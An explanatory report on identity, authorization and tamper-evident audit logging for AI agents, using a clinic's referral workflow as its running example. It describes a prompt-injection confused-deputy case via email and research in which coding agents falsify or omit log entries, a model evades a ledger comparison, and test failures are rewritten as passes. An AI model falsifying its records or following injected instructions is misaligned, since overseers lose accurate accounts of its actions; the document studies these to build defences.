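| SPIFFE identities | Widely deployed |
| OAuth token exchange | Published standard; support varies between products |
| Entra Agent ID | Microsoft product, introduced as a preview in 2025 |
| IETF model for agent identity | Working-group draft |
| NIST demonstration of agent identity | Planned |
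| Tokens tied to the exact values in a tool call | Under discussion |

### The IETF draft

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines existing and emerging standards into a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), without defining a new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required* describes the model as a stack in which each layer relies on the one below, starting with identifiers and credentials. The draft's authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI, so several firms that would have to support the model helped to write it.

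At the July meeting, most of the recorded speakers supported adopting the draft. One objected that the draft confused definitions, and another asked whether agents could be separated from workloads, the IETF's general term for running software. A third later doubted that every agent is a workload. This matters to the clinic because a small agent that has only an ID and a fixed secret may not fit the draft's model.

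The IETF's working group on workload identity then adopted the work and, by 9 September 2026, had replaced the original draft with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, so companies can't yet treat it as a finished standard. Some of the credential formats it relies on were still drafts in July, although their authors hoped to finish them before the IETF's November meeting.

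Vendors can adopt the model's established parts now, but a vendor that advertises "AIMS support" would be referring to a document whose requirements may change.

### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper released in February, describes a project proposed by NIST. NIST (2026) asked the public how organisations use agents, what new problems agents bring and which standards apply. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project would test identity and authorization practices in NIST's laboratories with commercial products and produce a practical guide.

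The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The listing for a conference talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still describes the demonstration as planned. NIST has meanwhile begun a series of blog posts, which continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They are aimed at federal agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). A clinic could also apply them to an agent's tokens, but they don't specify who should own an agent or what it may do.

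### Systems that accept only passwords or keys

Many companies have at least one system that, like the clinic's database, can't read a token. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because a key works for anyone who holds it and usually lasts a long time. They allow an agent to exchange its main credential for one that an older system accepts, but something still has to make that exchange.

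An alternative to a gateway is a secrets manager that creates temporary accounts. HashiCorp's Vault, for example, can create a database account when a program requests one and remove it after a set time. The clinic's database would still receive an ordinary username and password, but both would be new each night. An investigator could match the username in the database log with the request that created the account.

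If a system supports neither temporary accounts nor a gateway, the clinic has to use a fixed key. It can still give each workflow a separate key with the fewest possible permissions and replace that key on a schedule. So although the objection is a strong argument against removing every fixed credential at once, it gives little reason to keep sharing one password among several workflows.

### The gateway as a target

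A gateway that holds the passwords to all four of the clinic's systems is a target. An attacker who took it over could use all the passwords, and the requests would reach the databases from the expected address. A mistake by its administrator could have the same effect. If the gateway failed, no workflow could run. A secrets manager that can create database accounts carries a similar risk.

The clinic has already concentrated its passwords, however, because n8n encrypts them all under one master key. Moving them to a gateway takes them out of a product that many employees use to build workflows. An attacker who then broke into n8n could misuse the requests the agent is allowed to make but could not steal the passwords. The move improves security only if the clinic deletes the copies in n8n and maintains the gateway at least as carefully as it maintains n8n.

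The clinic can also limit the damage from a compromised gateway by denying the gateway's database account permission to delete patient records. If the clinic later added the billing workflow, it could give that workflow a separate gateway, so one break-in would not expose both databases. A small clinic may reasonably decide that a restricted service account is safer than a gateway that nobody has time to maintain.

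### Permitted actions that are still wrong

None of these measures would stop the original mistake. The referral agent has a valid identity and a token that lets it update patient records, so every check succeeds when it writes the daughter's date of birth.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between holding a valid token and having authority for a specific action. They describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate access uses it for someone who has no right to the result. For example, a stranger who can't change the database could email the referrals mailbox, telling the agent to replace a patient's phone number. The agent does have access to make the change, and its token looks the same whether the instruction came from a doctor or an attacker.

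They therefore want software to check each tool call as it happens, including whose authority it uses and where the content that prompted it came from. For the clinic, a gateway could let the agent add new patients from an email but hold back any change to an existing telephone number.

In September 2026, members of the IETF group discussed tying OAuth authorization to the exact values in a tool call (IETF, 2026). Transaction tokens, another unfinished IETF specification, already aim to lock details such as the amount of a payment. These methods would prevent someone from changing an approved value later in the process. They would not help if the model supplied the wrong value at the start, such as the daughter's date of birth, because the token would protect that value too.

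Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. An agent that can look up only one patient at a time can still copy the whole table in a few thousand permitted requests. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting such accumulated access as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The clinic could set a crude limit itself by having the gateway pause the workflow after sixty patients in one night, about twice the usual number, until someone reviews it.

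## Making agent records complete and hard to alter

If the referral agent passes every access check but still writes the daughter's date of birth, the clinic can only use its records to find out what went wrong. The records need enough detail to trace the mistake, and the clinic has to be able to tell whether anyone has left out or changed an entry.

### What one record should contain

Suppose the workflow reaches the patient database through a gateway that checks the agent's token. The table lists nine details the clinic would want about one update and compares them with the minimum in the March revision of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues (IETF, 2026).

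| Detail | Entry for the clinic's update | In the draft's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Person | None, because a schedule started the run; the owner is the practice manager | Yes, if the agent acts for someone |
| Agent and version | "clinic/referral-intake", prompt version 12, and the model's name | Identifier only |
| Authorization | Token 4490, which permits adding and updating records | The decision to allow or refuse |
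| Tool | Patient database | Yes |
| Arguments | Patient 20817, date of birth 3 May 2014 | No |
| Data touched | Read referral email 31; changed one patient record | Only the resource |
| Result | One record changed | No |
| Approval | None needed under the clinic's rules | Not separately |
| Time | 14 October, 02:00:14, run 8812 | Yes, with an identifier that links related events |

The draft's seven items also include any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access and its cause. These would help after a credential theft, but they wouldn't explain why a date was wrong.

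In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) criticises the minimum for omitting the arguments that determine an action's effect. A log could show that an agent had permission to send an email without showing who received it. In the clinic, the log could record "update patient" without the date of birth. OWASP, a group that publishes security advice, does ask for logs to include arguments in its 2026 list of risks for agents.

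The draft says that operators should be able to reconstruct a task's complete chain, including the resulting actions. That would be hard without the arguments, but "should" is weaker than the "must" attached to the seven items. Another IETF draft notes that the minimum leaves the record format to each implementer, so two products that follow it could produce logs that are hard to combine.

Surapani and colleagues want software to check where the content behind a tool call came from. The record should include that origin too, which for the clinic is the email's identifier. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let someone contest it afterwards.

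Records of approval need the same precision. Zhao gives a hypothetical case in which an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the authorization server has no matching grant. Kasselman (2026) would not accept that confirmation alone as authorization. Zhao wants each approval tied to the exact arguments it covers. If a receptionist approves a change to patient 20817, the record should include the date of birth she saw. Otherwise, if the date was wrong, the clinic can't tell whether she overlooked it or was never shown it.

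### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash-chained log, the software gives every entry a code that depends on the entry and on the code before it:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the new entry, `h_{i-1}` is the previous entry's code, and the two bars mean joining them end to end. `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a code of fixed length. Changing even one digit of the input produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same code.

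The table shows three entries from the clinic's run. The codes are invented and shortened to four characters; a real SHA-256 code has 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00:11, workflow read email 31 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:00:13, model returned date of birth 3 May 2014 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 02:00:14, workflow updated patient 20817 | a94b | 20d7 |

Suppose someone later changes the date in entry 2 to 12 September 1985, the patient's real date of birth, to hide the model's mistake. An auditor who recalculates the code for entry 2 gets e358 instead of a94b. If the person who changed the date also replaces a94b with e358, entry 2 passes the check, but entry 3 fails because its code depended on a94b.

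The person could then recalculate entry 3 and everything after it, since the formula is public. To guard against this, the software can also sign each entry with a private key. Anyone without the key could still recalculate the codes but couldn't produce valid signatures.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a log of this kind as part of a prototype for agents that work across organisations. Each entry contains the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments. In a short test, they changed each of these fields in turn and forged a signature, and the verification program flagged the altered entry every time. Adding an entry took about 24 microseconds on average over 5,000 repetitions on one laptop.

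The prototype ran as a simulation in a single process, so the test shows that the calculation works but not how well the log would resist an intruder on a real server. Because each entry contains only a hash of the arguments, the clinic would still need the original arguments to find the wrong date.

### What an intact chain leaves open

A hash chain protects log entries after the software has written them. The chain is still valid if the software never records an action or records it falsely.

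Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that an agent can falsify a hash-chained record without breaking the chain. They gave Aider, a coding agent, such a record and made it falsify the record during 28 runs. In 14 runs Aider left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Gaps also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, either for this reason or because it had rejected a tool call's argument, yet each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones across all the agents they tested, nearly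 all from SWE-agent.

Someone can also delete entries from the end of a log. If the clinic's log loses entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still verify, and neither shows that a third existed. Deleting an entry from the middle would break the chain. Nguyen and Husain's test confirmed the weakness, as their program caught changed entries but not entries deleted from the end.

A thief with the signing key could write a complete alternative history in which every code and signature is valid. The prototype signs entries with the organisation's own key, so the organisation's administrators could do the same. A patient who suspects the clinic of covering up a mistake would have to trust that the clinic had not rewritten the records this way.

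### Anchoring and storage outside the agent's reach

Anchoring means giving the latest code to an outside party. After each night's run, the clinic could send its IT contractor the number of entries and the final code, such as "3 entries, 20d7", without any patient details. If someone later removed entry 3 or rewrote entry 2, the log would no longer match what the contractor holds, even if that person had the signing key.

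A public timestamping service can sign a code together with the time, which proves that the code existed by then. Dai and colleagues used one for their own log. But the clinic would normally keep the signed receipt and could delete it along with the entries. The contractor is a better safeguard against such deletion because it expects a message every morning and would notice if none arrived.

Anchoring can't correct entries that were false when written, and it doesn't protect entries written since the last anchor. An intruder who broke in at 2:03 a.m. could change that night's entries before the clinic sent the code. More frequent anchors shorten the unprotected period. Nguyen and Husain suggest external anchoring for their design but did not build it.

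The log should also be stored where the agent cannot change it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agents that run on a user's own computer. In all four, the code that restricts access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes control of such an agent through a malicious message may therefore be able to get past the file restrictions and alter a log stored on the same computer.

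n8n's log streaming already sends events to another system, but the clinic has to make sure that the n8n server holds no credential that can change or delete them there. Some storage services offer a write-once setting, which stops anyone from deleting a file until a set date. The clinic would need to choose that date carefully, since it could not remove patient data that entered the log by accident.

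Separate storage also protects the log from an administrator's mistake or an intruder. An attacker on one of VulnCheck's decoy servers switched off that server's audit logging. That would stop new entries, but a separately stored log would keep the earlier ones, and the sudden stop would alert anyone monitoring it.

### A second record of the same run

Zhao gives a short proof that an agent's own log can't show that the log is complete. Suppose a firm requires a person to approve every outside email, and the agent sends two approved emails in March and logs both. If it had also sent a third without approval and not logged it, the firm would have the same log, with the same signatures and hash codes. An auditor who reads only that log can therefore never establish that the firm followed its rule.

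To reach that conclusion, the auditor needs a record that the agent and its operators don't control, such as the log of a mail gateway that every outside email must pass through. Disproving the firm's claim takes only one unapproved email, provided that the list of approvals is complete. If the list has been lost, Zhao treats the question as undecidable and the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping.

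The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that nobody can forge it. Zhao did not test the auditing method on a real agent, and the paper's cases are constructed for teaching.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record by running five coding agents on 14 programming tasks and keeping a ledger outside each agent's software. The ledger recorded every request to the model, every reply, every program the agent started and every file it changed. A program then compared the ledger with the agent's own record to find what the record had left out and what the agent's software had added or altered.

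The researchers also asked people and language models to judge records without the ledger. They had removed, changed or added one item in each altered copy, carefully enough that a strong model couldn't tell which version was altered even when it saw both.

| Method | Altered records it reported | Unaltered records it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading the record | 49% | 5% |
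| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reading the record | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the record | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The readers judged 115 altered records and 115 originals. The bottom row comes from later runs with GPT-5.5. The researchers set all the comparison rules for those runs before the records existed, so they could not have fitted the rules to the results. The change of records does not easily explain such a large difference.

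A model also tried to defeat the comparison after the researchers gave it the rules. It failed whenever it wrote new text, but succeeded in all 35 attempts to reuse a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. The researchers added one line to the program so that each genuine sentence could count only once, and the next 50 attempts failed.

The ledger needs to record actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the researchers made the agent's software change a failed test result into a pass before the model saw it. The false result appeared in both the record and the ledger's copy of the messages. The ledger's separate record of programs revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

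An operator could also falsify the ledger. The ledger can be checked against the model provider's copies, and the two matched exactly for the 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. A clinic with a zero-retention agreement would have no provider copies to compare.

These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and nobody has shown that the same rates apply to office workflows. The ledger can also record whether a run's final program succeeded but not its output, because that output never goes back to the model. This gap matters for the clinic because the nightly workflow updates the patient database after the model answers. The clinic would need the gateway to record that update, including the new date of birth, and then compare it with n8n's execution record.

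n8n probably starts with the same weakness as the tested software, since it writes its own account of each run. Dai and colleagues looked for an independently checkable record in sixteen agent frameworks and found none. A language model made that assessment from the source code, and a second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

### Joining records with OpenTelemetry

The clinic can compare entries only if it knows which ones belong together. OpenTelemetry assigns each run a trace ID, which appears in every span (the record of one step) within that run. Each span also includes the ID of the span that caused it, so an investigator can see that a particular model answer led to a particular database step. OpenTelemetry's conventions standardize the names of details such as the model and the tool, so one search can cover logs from several products.

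Systems pass the trace ID to one another in a header defined by Trace Context, a web standard. If n8n and the gateway both support the standard, their log entries for the same update will share an ID. The patient database can't read the header, but the gateway could add the ID as a comment at the end of each database command. A database log that keeps full commands would then contain the ID, so the clinic would no longer have to match the database entry to the run by time and patient.

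*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes using such an ID to connect records from different organisations. In its example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If each party keeps its own records under a shared ID, the user can find out where the request went wrong.

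They also explain why Trace Context isn't enough for an audit. The standard carries no information about who is acting, for whom or with what permission. They write that an agent's own records can be useful telemetry but can't by themselves prove anything to an outsider. A shared ID shows only that two systems labelled their entries the same way, and a compromised agent can attach a genuine ID to a false entry.

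Sampling adds to the problem, as does leaving out prompts and answers by default. The clinic would have to keep every run that changes a patient record, along with its arguments.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft describes an architecture but reports no tests, and the IETF has not adopted it. A request for an IETF meeting on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists OpenTelemetry only as a project that might implement the work, so a clinic that turns on OpenTelemetry today doesn't get these audit records.

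### What official and expert guidance asks for

Official bodies agree that companies should be able to trace what their agents do, but they differ on how much detail to ask for. In its governance framework for agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to extend identity management to agents so that they can track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. The clinic could do this by giving its workflow an identity and an owner, even if its log left out the arguments of tool calls.

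Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 went further, advising developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. They also advised organisations that deploy agents to protect these logs against tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records coherent.

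A reasoning trace could help the clinic see why the model chose the daughter's date, but it is still the model's own account. Dai and colleagues found that model readers overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. An auditor should therefore check a trace against the email and the database before relying on it.

The joint guidance from national cyber security agencies limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a clinic that followed it fully would not run the referral workflow, however good the logs were.

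NIST's recent drafts are little help with logging. Zhao explains that the July 2026 draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later. It therefore has no field for an approval step or for the rules that determine whether an agent's action takes effect. The August draft is about evaluation. NIST's older audit controls are more specific about log entries but don't mention language models.

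| Guidance | Who should act | What to record or do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF draft on agent identity | Organisations that deploy agents | Seven items, in records that reveal tampering | No, an unfinished draft |
| IMDA's framework | Organisations that build or deploy agents | Each agent's behaviour and who is accountable | No |
| Advice from the Singapore meeting | Developers, deployers and whoever coordinates several agents | Inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning | No |
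| Joint guidance from cyber agencies | Organisations that adopt agents | Use distinct identities; avoid fragmented logs | No |
| NIST's July and August drafts | Developers and evaluators | Documentation and evaluation, not a log of each action | No |

A contract can still make a document in this table binding. For example, a hospital could require its agent vendor to record the seven items and the arguments. Otherwise, the clinic's enforceable duties come from the health, payment and data protection rules that apply to its data.

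Two technical standards may eventually settle more of the details of logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the final-draft stage in August 2026, and prEN 18229-1, a European one, was awaiting approval in late September. The European standard could matter most to providers of high-risk systems, who will need a practical way to meet the AI Act's logging duty.

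### What complete records cost

Storage would be cheap for the clinic. If it writes four three-kilobyte entries for each of 31 referrals a day, they come to about 136 megabytes a year. In the GPT-5.5 tests, the ledger had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the agents rewrote their whole file at every step. At the higher figure, the clinic's records and ledger together would need about half a gigabyte a year. Scanned letters would add more, and a company with thousands of runs an hour would have significant storage costs.

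The hash chain would add almost nothing. At Nguyen and Husain's measured speed, 124 entries would take about three milliseconds a night.

Staff time costs more. Spending one minute checking each referral's entries would take about 190 hours a year. Judging by how participants did in Dai and colleagues' study, it would also catch few careful alterations. A program that compares two records can check every entry and leave only the mismatches for a person.

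But that program needs maintenance. Dai and colleagues needed a separate rule of 15 to 26 lines for each record format, plus a list of harmless differences to ignore. On one set of new records, the list they had prepared in advance wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they extended the list, it wrongly flagged only one. A clinic with a similar initial error rate would get a false alarm about every third night, and an n8n update that changed the format could bring the false alarms back. If nobody has time to correct the rules, staff will probably start to ignore the alarms.

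Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed for the check, and limiting who can see them and how long they are kept, because a second record is another copy of patient data.

If the clinic can make only one improvement, it should be the gateway's log rather than a hash chain on n8n's own records. The chain would reveal later edits to those records, but the gateway's log could also reveal updates that n8n never recorded. The clinic could then send the log's latest code to the IT contractor each morning at little extra cost.
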